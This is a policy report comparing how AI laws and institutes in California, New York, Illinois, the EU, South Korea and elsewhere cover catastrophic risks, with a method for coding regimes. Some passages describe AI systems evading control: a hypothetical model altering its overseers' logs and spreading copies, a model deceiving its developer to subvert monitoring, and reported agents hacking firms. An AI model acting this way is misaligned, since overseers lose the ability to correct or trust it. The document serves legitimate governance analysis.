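# Which Catastrophic AI Risks National Laws and Institutes Cover

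## The five risks and the national regimes compared

Catastrophic AI risks are dangers from AI systems that could kill large numbers of people or cause very large damage. Since 2023, governments have responded with binding laws, official guidance that has no legal force (soft law), and public bodies that test advanced models. Together, these make up a jurisdiction's AI regime. Regimes differ in how strict they are and in which dangers they cover, and a regime can be strict about one danger without covering another.

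A common claim in AI policy is that governments regulate deliberate misuse and present harms such as discrimination, but rarely misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. This claim is hard to check because a statute may name a danger without requiring anything to be done about it, or may impose a duty broad enough to cover a danger it never mentions. Coverage therefore has to include both how far a regime names a risk and how far it attaches a duty, test or penalty to that risk.

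### Five dangers, and who does the harm

The first risk is biological and chemical misuse. For example, a person with some laboratory training may want to release a pathogen in a city but keep failing at the practical steps. A chatbot that diagnoses each failure might help them succeed. The main concern is uplift, which is the help a model provides beyond what the person could already have done with a library and a search engine. Laws usually group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

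In a large cyberattack, an extortion gang might use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) to attack the networks of every electricity distributor in a region and black out several at once.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might use a model in its own research, find months later that the model has been altering the logs its overseers read, and learn on trying to switch it off that copies are running on rented machines elsewhere. Misalignment is one possible cause. A much milder, related incident has already occurred. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European Commission's preparations to investigate the two American developers over agents that hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a site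 where people share AI models.

One risk is the theft of model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. An intelligence service that bribed an engineer for the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model as it liked. The harm is indirect: the thief could use the model to create the other risks, and the original developer would be unable to monitor that use or cut it off.

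Power concentration is the risk that a small group in a state or company uses AI to gain or keep power without effective checks. People seizing power have always needed officials, analysts and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to help. If an AI model could do their work, a president's office would depend less on their cooperation.

These scenarios differ in who does the harm and whether they intend it, which affects what a law has to do. The would-be poisoner intends harm and uses the model as a tool, so a law can enlist the developer to block that use. When a developer loses control of a model, nobody intended the result, so a law has to make the developer look for faults in its own product. In the case of the president's office, the people who control the model do the harm, so an effective rule would have to bind the developer's owners or the state itself. A cyberattack can be deliberate,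 if a gang directs it, or accidental, if an unsupervised agent starts it. The theft of a model's weights begins as an ordinary crime and can lead to any of the other harms.

### What makes a model a frontier model

Legislators wanted rules that would cover the most capable models, which they called frontier models, and exempt the thousands of people who train small ones. They mostly chose to identify frontier models by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, engineers estimate compute with a rule of thumb: training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations, and a model ten times larger trained on the same text needs about 10^26.

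Those two numbers are also the thresholds in the main laws. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, which comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The EU uses 10^25. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026), a model above that threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or amend the threshold itself. A developer may rebut the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's law, did not change the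 threshold.

Compute is a crude measure of risk. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules had the opposite concern, that a compute threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years.

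No one outside the companies knows exactly how many models pass either threshold. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed an estimated three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. CSIS infers from these estimates that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That looks too narrow, since Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so a list of public estimates is better read as a minimum.

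Laws on frontier models tend to require a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The leading companies wrote these frameworks before any law required them. An AI institute is a public body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced models or researches their risks. The best-known examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many institutes can test models but have no power over the developers.

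### California's definition of a catastrophe

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law whose wording other American states have copied. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the definition of catastrophic risk, which works as a series of conditions that must all hold:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and it arises from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
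2. The developer's activity would materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model does at least one of three listed things.

The list covers three kinds of conduct. The first is expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The second is conduct without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third is evading the control of the model's developer or user. Because the second applies only without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack that people direct closely may fall outside it, however much the model contributes.

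The numerical limits also exclude a lot of harm. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property stays below both limits, as do two separate incidents that kill 30 people each. A fall in share prices never counts, however large, because the statute disregards any loss in equity value.

SB 53 excludes three things from its definition of catastrophic risk. The first is information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). This exclusion reflects the idea of uplift, so a model that repeats a public textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the Act. The second is harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is lawful activity of the federal government, which is clearly relevant to power concentration.

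The statute also defines a "critical safety incident", which triggers a duty to report and has a lower threshold than catastrophic risk. The term covers loss of control that injures even one person, and unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On this wording, agents that broke into four companies and hurt nobody would probably not be reportable unless they had also deceived their developer in that way. In the Act's findings, the drafters mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, but they give no example of harm by the people who own or command the model.

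SB 53 regulates developers in two tiers. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it on release, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for the models they use internally. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these larger developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under the Act's own penalty clause.

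### The European Act and its voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly. It covers "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on providers whose models carry systemic risk. *Article 55*, in an annotated copy of the Act maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists those duties. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

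The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so an event that killed forty people could qualify, as could a serious effect on elections. The article does not name specific dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control, but Recital 110, which is explanatory and not binding on its own, gives some examples.

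The names come in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors;
- loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
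- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these four risks as ones that providers must always assess. Providers must also draw up their own list of further risks, for which the Code gives examples in an appendix, including "risks from concentration of power". Being an example there is much weaker than being one of the four. Theft of weights is also not one of the four, but the Code treats it more firmly because a separate commitment requires security against unauthorised access and model theft. The Code includes misalignment as a possible source of loss of control.

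The Code binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's own caution that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate means of meeting it. All of them must therefore deal with systemic risk, though the Code's list of what to look for is only an agreed interpretation of that duty.

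CSIS concludes from its comparison that no American state law covers as many models as the European rules do, or as broad a range of risks and harms. That is accurate about breadth, but California's text is stronger in one respect. SB 53 includes a model's evasion of control in the binding definition on which every framework and risk assessment depends. Among the European rules, only the Code names loss of control in a list of duties.

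### Where each regime stands in December 2026

In the EU, the duties on models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The first test came within three months. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was inquiring into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent hacks. Formal investigations could open this month, according to Stanciuc, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the conduct. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development. If the narrower reading prevails, much of Europe's coverage of loss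 of control will begin only when a model goes on the market.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened registration for developers in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusions.

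Illinois signed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client note. One of those duties is the law's main novelty, an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result.

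| Regime | Model threshold (training operations) | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | above 10^26 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | above 10^26 | 72 hours | an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | above 10^26 | 72 hours, in the engrossed text | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
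| EU | above 10^25, presumed | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | AI Office |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers of Congress in September.

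The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models either. Its AI Security Institute tests these models with the developers' cooperation. The chairs of the EU Code remarked that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

China governs AI through several instruments instead of one general statute. Binding measures on generative AI services offered to the public have applied since August 2023, and labelling rules since September 2025. A non-binding national AI safety governance framework covers more extreme risks. South Korea has a general AI statute, in force since 22 January 2026, that includes safety duties for large models. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets out principles and government responsibilities but carries no penalties. The country has had an AI institute since 2024. India and Singapore also have institutes and rely on guidance for frontier models.

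### Why American states stand beside nations

This comparison of countries includes California, New York and Illinois because they have passed the only binding US laws on these risks. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and New York's Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, which few commercial models could avoid. A safety framework that a company writes for one state therefore in effect covers the whole country.

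State law is still only a limited substitute for federal law. States do not run the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or export controls, which matter for weight theft and power concentration. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Preemption is a real possibility. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious draft discussed by Senate negotiators, which would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on developers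 and let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on which text becomes law, American coverage could shrink to very little or become stricter than Europe's.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Counting each state separately would therefore suggest that three governments each decided to cover loss of control, when two of them adopted wording that the first had already settled.

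## How to decide whether a regime covers a risk

Before counting the governments that cover loss of control, a researcher has to decide how to treat copied wording, because that determines whether Illinois adds to the total. Every other entry in a comparison of regimes depends on a similar decision. In this kind of work, which social scientists call coding, a reader asks a fixed set of questions about each text and records the answers in a table, here with a row for each regime and a column for each risk. Two people who ask the same questions should fill in a cell the same way. When they don't, they can use the written questions to find the point on which they disagreed.

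### The steps in order

1. Fix the list of instruments and a closing date. The list should take in statutes, decrees, codes, official guidance and the documents that set up public bodies.
2. Find the passages, using the same search terms for every regime, and copy them word for word.
3. Record whether the passage names the risk.
4. Record what anyone has to do about it: nothing, assess it, test for it, report it, or refrain from something.
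5. Record who bears that duty: the developer, a company that deploys the model, or a public authority.
6. Record whether the duty applies before the model's release.
7. Record whether the instrument has legal force.
8. Record who enforces the duty, and with what penalty.
9. Record every exclusion, including any that sits in a different instrument.
10. Record a confirmed absence only after finishing the search. An unfinished search gets a separate mark.

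The steps are in this order to guard against bias. A coder who starts from the risk and collects instruments afterwards will search longer in regimes where they expect to find something, so the table will show the pattern they expected. Timing has its own step because a report filed after someone has released a pathogen or copied a model's weights comes too late to prevent the harm.

The cell for theft of model weights under California's SB 53 is an example. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention model theft, but the text that AGORA archives lists ten things a safety framework must describe, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The statute therefore names the risk, and it requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow an account of those practices. This duty applies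 before release and is legally binding, with civil penalties for violations. Under exclusions, the coder notes that smaller frontier developers have no such duty, and that a large one may redact the published text to protect trade secrets or security. The Act sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer with weak defences could describe them honestly and comply. A filled cell therefore records that a rule exists but gives little indication of how much it improves safety.

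### A scale with five levels

Steps 3 to 9 produce seven answers per cell, too many to compare at a glance. A short ordinal scale, which ranks entries without measuring the distance between them, reduces those answers to a single level.

| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Absent | A finished search found no provision | Frontier-model rules in South Africa |
| 1. Mentioned | An official text names the risk and asks nobody to act on it | The loss-of-control example in SB 53's findings, taken alone |
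| 2. Assessed or tested | A public body examines models for the risk, or developers let it do so voluntarily | The UK institute's testing |
| 3. Duty on developers | An instrument tells developers to act, without a penalty for those who ignore it | The EU Code's commitment on model theft, for signatories |
| 4. Enforceable duty | Law in force obliges developers to act, and an authority can penalise a breach | SB 53's framework duty on CBRN weapons |

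A cell takes the highest level that any instrument in the regime reaches.

Each cut-off for coverage favours some countries over others. Counting everything from level 1 upwards favours governments that publish many strategies and white papers. Starting at level 2 favours countries with a well-funded AI institute. Ranking duties above testing favours legislators, because a state that obliges developers to write a document outranks a country whose experts examine the models themselves, even if those experts know far more about the danger. Starting at level 4 favours legal systems that rely on fines and undervalues places where companies treat official advice as binding.

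The top two levels are also based on the assumption that the developer is the right party to bind. This is reasonable for biological misuse and loss of control but not for power concentration, where the people who do the harm may own the developer or run the state, and a rule that restrains a ministry would score nothing on the scale. When coding power concentration, the coder therefore has to read the level together with the entry on who bears the duty.

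Averages are best avoided because they can give the same score to regimes that offer different levels of protection. A regime with one enforceable duty and four empty cells has the same total as one that mentions four risks but does nothing about any of them.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing research to this procedure. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil and South Korea. The study searched their official sources, with a cut-off of 30 July 2026, and identified 101 instruments and 382 positive provisions. A positive provision is a passage that does something in one of four areas: assessing systemic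 risk; evaluating models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

An instrument had to pass an eight-step test to be included in the study. The researchers first confirmed the jurisdiction and looked for a definition of general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class, such as generative AI. They set national strategies apart and required every other instrument to contain at least one passage directing an identified actor to do something. Next they looked for provisions that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI. They then checked that the instrument was still current, classified its legal form, and decided whether to include it. An instrument that lacked either the definition or the risk-specific provisions could still qualify if it had the other.

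The researchers automatically counted any provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift as specific to general-purpose AI, even if the rest of the instrument covered AI in general. They scanned for these provisions before applying the general test, because that test tended to exclude an instrument before anyone reached them. This is sensible, but it means the researchers looked harder for these two risks than for others. Comparing CBRN misuse with loss of control is fair on their data, since both were treated the same way, but comparing either with cyberattacks or power concentration is less reliable.

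The study also recorded the absence of coverage as a finding, but only after a researcher had gone through every class of official source and an outside expert had seen the jurisdiction's results without pointing to a further instrument. Otherwise, the result was recorded as "coverage uncertain". The study found no coverage in South Africa in any of the four areas, because the only candidate, a draft national policy, was withdrawn in April 2026.

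However, most of the 205 confirmed absences must refer to something smaller than a jurisdiction's coverage of an area, probably single instruments, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only eighty combinations. Each absence also means that a type of rule, such as a reporting duty, is missing, not that no rule covers a risk. The absences therefore don't show that a country has no provision on stolen weights.

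The largest limits concern scope. Schwab and colleagues left out China and the United States, including US state laws such as SB 53 and its copies. They also excluded defence and national security law, because governments often don't publish it and a researcher can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. This removes much of the relevant material on power concentration. Court rulings and most voluntary industry commitments are out too. The framework draws partly on the EU's AI Act, and the researchers concede that the EU's strong results reflect this as well as the law's content.

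They assessed an instrument's legal form separately from the force of its wording, which is worth copying because the two can differ. Most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements were not in binding law. Guidance can also have more force in practice than its text shows. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### What AGORA and the MIT mapping add

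AGORA, the archive that holds the copy of SB 53, is the obvious place to look for the American texts that Schwab and colleagues left out. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory runs the archive and has kept updating it, and a version of its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is dated June. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA includes laws, regulations and standards that address AI "directly and substantively". It aims to hold all such federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, but its coverage of American states and other countries is ad hoc.

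Annotators read each document and decide which of 77 tags apply, based only on the operative text, the part with practical effect. A second annotator then reviews the tags. In the archived record, SB 53's tags had not yet been reviewed.

Two of AGORA's rules matter for catastrophic risks. The first excludes general laws that happen to apply to AI. AGORA therefore leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though it would include guidance applying the act to discriminatory AI. By the same logic, it excludes old statutes on biological weapons or computer crime, so a country that relies on such statutes will appear to cover less than it does.

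Under the other rule, annotators tag each segment of a document on its own, without looking up terms defined elsewhere. SB 53 describes weapons and loss of control in its definitions, but the later section that imposes its duties uses only the term "catastrophic risk". The segment tags could therefore record the danger in one place and the duty in another, with nothing to link them. The tags for the whole document would include both, but they wouldn't show that the duty applies to the danger.

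The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has used a language model to classify the archive's documents against a list of 24 risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. According to CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran it on more than 950 documents. The current map covers over 1,000 documents, most of them American, from a snapshot of 23 March 2026. A systematic validation is still under way.

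The model scores each document on each risk: 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. Using these scores, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure and lack of robustness are among the most covered risks, and centralisation of power is among the least.

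The high rank of governance failure looks doubtful. Under the scoring rules, a document counts only if it addresses how governance might fail, and describing committees and procedures isn't enough. But the Initiative warns that the model tends to count governance language as coverage, which would push this category up. The low rank of power centralisation is harder to explain that way, since overstating coverage would tend to raise it.

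*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scores to 684 federal documents and splits coverage into two measures. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those that score 3, meaning they set out real measures. If 171 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 57 of those scored 3, its breadth would be 25% and its depth 33%. Depth was below 50% for nearly every risk. The collection mixes enacted and proposed texts, and Hung and colleagues say it mainly measures "documentary attention".

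| | Schwab and colleagues | AGORA | MIT mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they code | single provisions | segments, then documents | whole documents |
| Who codes | one researcher per jurisdiction, mostly with a model's help | two human annotators | a language model |
| United States | excluded | most of the collection | most of the collection |
| General laws that predate AI | out, unless the text targets AI-specific harm | out | out |
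| Bills | included, with their status | included, with their status | included, with their status |

None of the three sources can fill the table of regimes and risks by itself. Schwab and colleagues offer the best rules for deciding whether a regime covers a risk, AGORA has the largest collection of American text, and the MIT mapping gives a rough idea of what lawmakers talk about. Schwab and colleagues have published their lists of instruments and definitions, but they release the coded provisions only on request, so outsiders can't yet check their reading clause by clause.

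### South Korea, coded two ways

South Korea's Framework Act on AI is the hardest case for any of these methods. Among the twenty jurisdictions, only South Korea and the EU have laws that place binding, economy-wide duties to assess and manage risk on companies that build general-purpose models. This account follows Schwab and colleagues' reading of the Korean texts. They found that the Act names no catastrophic danger, and they matched its wording to cross-cutting risk, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability.

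The Act's Enforcement Decree, dated 22 January 2026, narrows the class to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and also meet both a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk based on training compute alone, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean class.

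Under a "named" rule, a risk counts only if the text mentions it or plainly describes it. A coder applying this rule to the Korean Act would enter 0 for biological misuse. The Act mentions public health, but public health is what a biological attack would damage, not the attack itself. The other four Korean cells are also 0. The Act's mention of critical infrastructure doesn't count as naming cyberattacks, because infrastructure is likewise a target.

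Under a "functional" rule, the coder checks whether the duty, as written, would require a developer to address the risk if its model posed it. A model that could help someone cause an epidemic is a risk to public health, so if it met the three conditions, its developer would have to assess and manage that risk, whatever the Act calls it. The entry becomes 3, or 4 if the coder can also find an authority and a penalty attached to that duty.

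So the same statute moves from the bottom of the scale to near the top, although its text has not changed. Schwab and colleagues seem to have had trouble with the same law. Their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their findings list Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company behind the model.

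The named rule favours recent statutes whose drafters followed the debate about frontier models, which in practice means those of California and the states that copied it. It disadvantages Korea and the EU, whose Article 55 refers to systemic risk in general and leaves the specific risks to be named in the voluntary Code. The functional rule favours broad statutes and has no obvious limit. On a generous reading, a general duty not to injure people through negligence would cover a runaway AI system. One way to limit the rule is to require the coder to quote both the duty and the words that bring the danger within it, and to enter nothing if the second quotation is missing.

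Neither rule is simply correct, so it is better to record both answers. The Korean Act fits poorly with the claim that governments address misuse and neglect misalignment. It covers neither danger under the named rule and probably covers both under the functional rule, though loss of control fits the Act's wording less easily than an epidemic does.

### Checking that two coders agree

Rules this delicate need to be tested, usually by having two people code the same cells independently. In a hypothetical test with ten regimes and five risks, each person would code 50 cells, recording only whether the regime covers the risk.

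| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 cells (18 yes and 22 no), or 0.80, but some agreement would be expected by chance. The first coder says yes in 24 cells (0.48) and the second in 22 (0.44). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.48 × 0.44 = 0.21 of the cells and both would say no in 0.52 × 0.56 = 0.29, for a chance agreement of about 0.50.

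Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the coders actually filled:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.60 is on the border between moderate and substantial agreement. The next step is to check whether the ten disputed cells have a single cause. If the first coder used the functional rule and the second used the named rule, South Korea alone could account for five of the six cells that only the first coder marked yes.

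Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every cell has the same answer, as may happen for power concentration. In another 50 invented cells, both coders say yes in 2, both say no in 40, and they split 4 each way in the other 8. They agree on 84% of the cells, more than before. But because each coder says no 88% of the time, they would agree on 79% by chance, and kappa drops to 0.24. For a column like that, it is better to publish the full table of agreements next to the coefficient. When coders use all five levels, weighted kappa also makes sense, because a dispute between levels 3 and 4 matters less than one between 0 and 4.

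Few figures show how well coders agree when they classify laws, but research on company documents gives some idea. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reports kappas of 0.43 to 0.72 between human coders who judged only whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. A language model agreed with the humans more than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.88.

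Agreement between coders tends to fall as the question gets more specific. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, measured agreement between a model and a human by dividing the number of labels both assigned by the number either assigned. The result was 0.73 for the type of mention but only 0.33 for which of ten risks the passage concerned. Part of that gap arose because the model added labels the human had missed, and without a second human coder, we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

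High agreement between a reader and a model doesn't prove accuracy either. If a model and a tired reader both label governance language as coverage, they will agree and both be wrong. Schwab and colleagues instead had one researcher code each jurisdiction, check every model-proposed value, and bring in a second researcher for low-confidence records. Outside experts then reviewed the results by country. This process is probably better at catching missing statutes than clauses that two lawyers would read in opposite ways.

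### Errors that change the answer

The most common mistake is to count mentions, which favors regimes with more text. The dataset of Schwab and colleagues has 44 positive provisions for the UK and 16 for South Korea. Twelve of the UK provisions are binding, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none of the 12 places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The study creates one record per section of an instrument, so its counts reflect the amount of relevant text rather than the strength of the obligations.

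Coders also infer a risk from the issuing body's sector. For example, they assume that a central bank's guidance concerns financial stability, or that an energy ministry's plan concerns attacks on the grid. Schwab and colleagues allowed a risk code only where a specific passage supported it, whatever the issuing body's sector. Without that rule, coders record their own expectations in the table.

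Exclusions are easy to overlook because they often appear far from the duty they limit. Korea's Act doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, but it leaves the extent of that exclusion to the decree, so a reader can't tell from the Act alone how wide the gap is. In SB 53, the exclusion for lawful federal activity is a single line in the definitions, and it removes a large part of what a coder might otherwise enter under power concentration.

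Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would impose mandatory duties on AI providers. A coder who treated the bills as law would place these countries near the top of the scale, but none of the bills had passed by the end of July 2026, and Brazil's had been before the legislature for more than three years. The New York and Illinois laws pose a milder version of the problem in December 2026, because they have passed but don't take effect until 1 January 2027. The coding scheme of Schwab and colleagues has a value for such laws, "adopted not yet in force", but a table that uses it for these two will need correcting within the month.

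## Biological and chemical weapons

AI law covers the use of a model to make a biological or chemical weapon more clearly than it covers the other four risks. The three American state laws and the EU's Code all name this risk. It is also the easiest of the five to define. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes CBRN risk as the misuse of a capable model with a direct path to harm, so drafters know who the wrongdoer is and which event they want to prevent. They find it harder to specify how much help from a model is too much.

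### Expert-level assistance in California

California's SB 53 covers a frontier model that provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The Act doesn't define "expert-level", but the natural reading is help as good as an expert would give, whoever receives it. Help to a trained microbiologist would then count as much as help to a beginner. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and comes first.

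The Act's exclusion for information already public in "substantially similar form" then narrows this. The table applies both tests to invented cases, assuming the Act's other conditions, such as the number of casualties, are met.

| What the model does | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a textbook's account of how a toxin harms the body | No | The textbook is public |
| Summarises an obscure published paper | Probably not | The paper is public, however hard it is to find |
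| Combines dozens of papers into one plan suited to the user's equipment | Disputable | Each fact is public, but the plan is not |
| Works out why the user's own experiment failed | Yes | No public source contains the diagnosis |
| Gives expert advice that only a rival's chatbot also gives | Yes | Another foundation model is not a public source under the Act |
| Gives confident advice that is wrong | No | The help is not expert-level |

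The third case matters most, because models are good at pulling scattered material together. A developer would argue that the model had added no new facts. The attorney general could reply that the exclusion depends on the form of the information as well as its content, and that nobody had published the plan. The attorney general's argument seems to fit the wording better, but no court has settled the question. The rule about rival chatbots also prevents developers from excusing a dangerous answer by pointing to each other's products.

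Models reached expert level on written tests before California passed the Act. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by a senior author of the laboratory trial described below. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the scores behind such comparisons as 43.8% for the leading model and 22.1% for the virologists. But a model that answers exam questions well may not be much help to someone working in a laboratory.

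SB 53 requires large frontier developers to define their own capability thresholds and describe their mitigations, but it prescribes no test or pass mark for measuring the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with its Claude models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that the company blocked these chats voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. Gounder is right about the individual chats, since the Act doesn't oblige anyone to refuse a particular request. But the general claim is too strong, because a large frontier developer that promises such blocks in its safety framework is legally required to keep that promise.

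### The European description and its duties

The CBRN entry in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, covers accidents as well as attacks, and extends from the design and acquisition of weapons or materials to their use. It therefore clearly covers help with obtaining a pathogen, while under California's text a lawyer would have to argue that obtaining the pathogen is part of "creation". A model can qualify by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Under the second criterion, a model that made a skilled group's weapon deadlier would qualify even if it did not help beginners.

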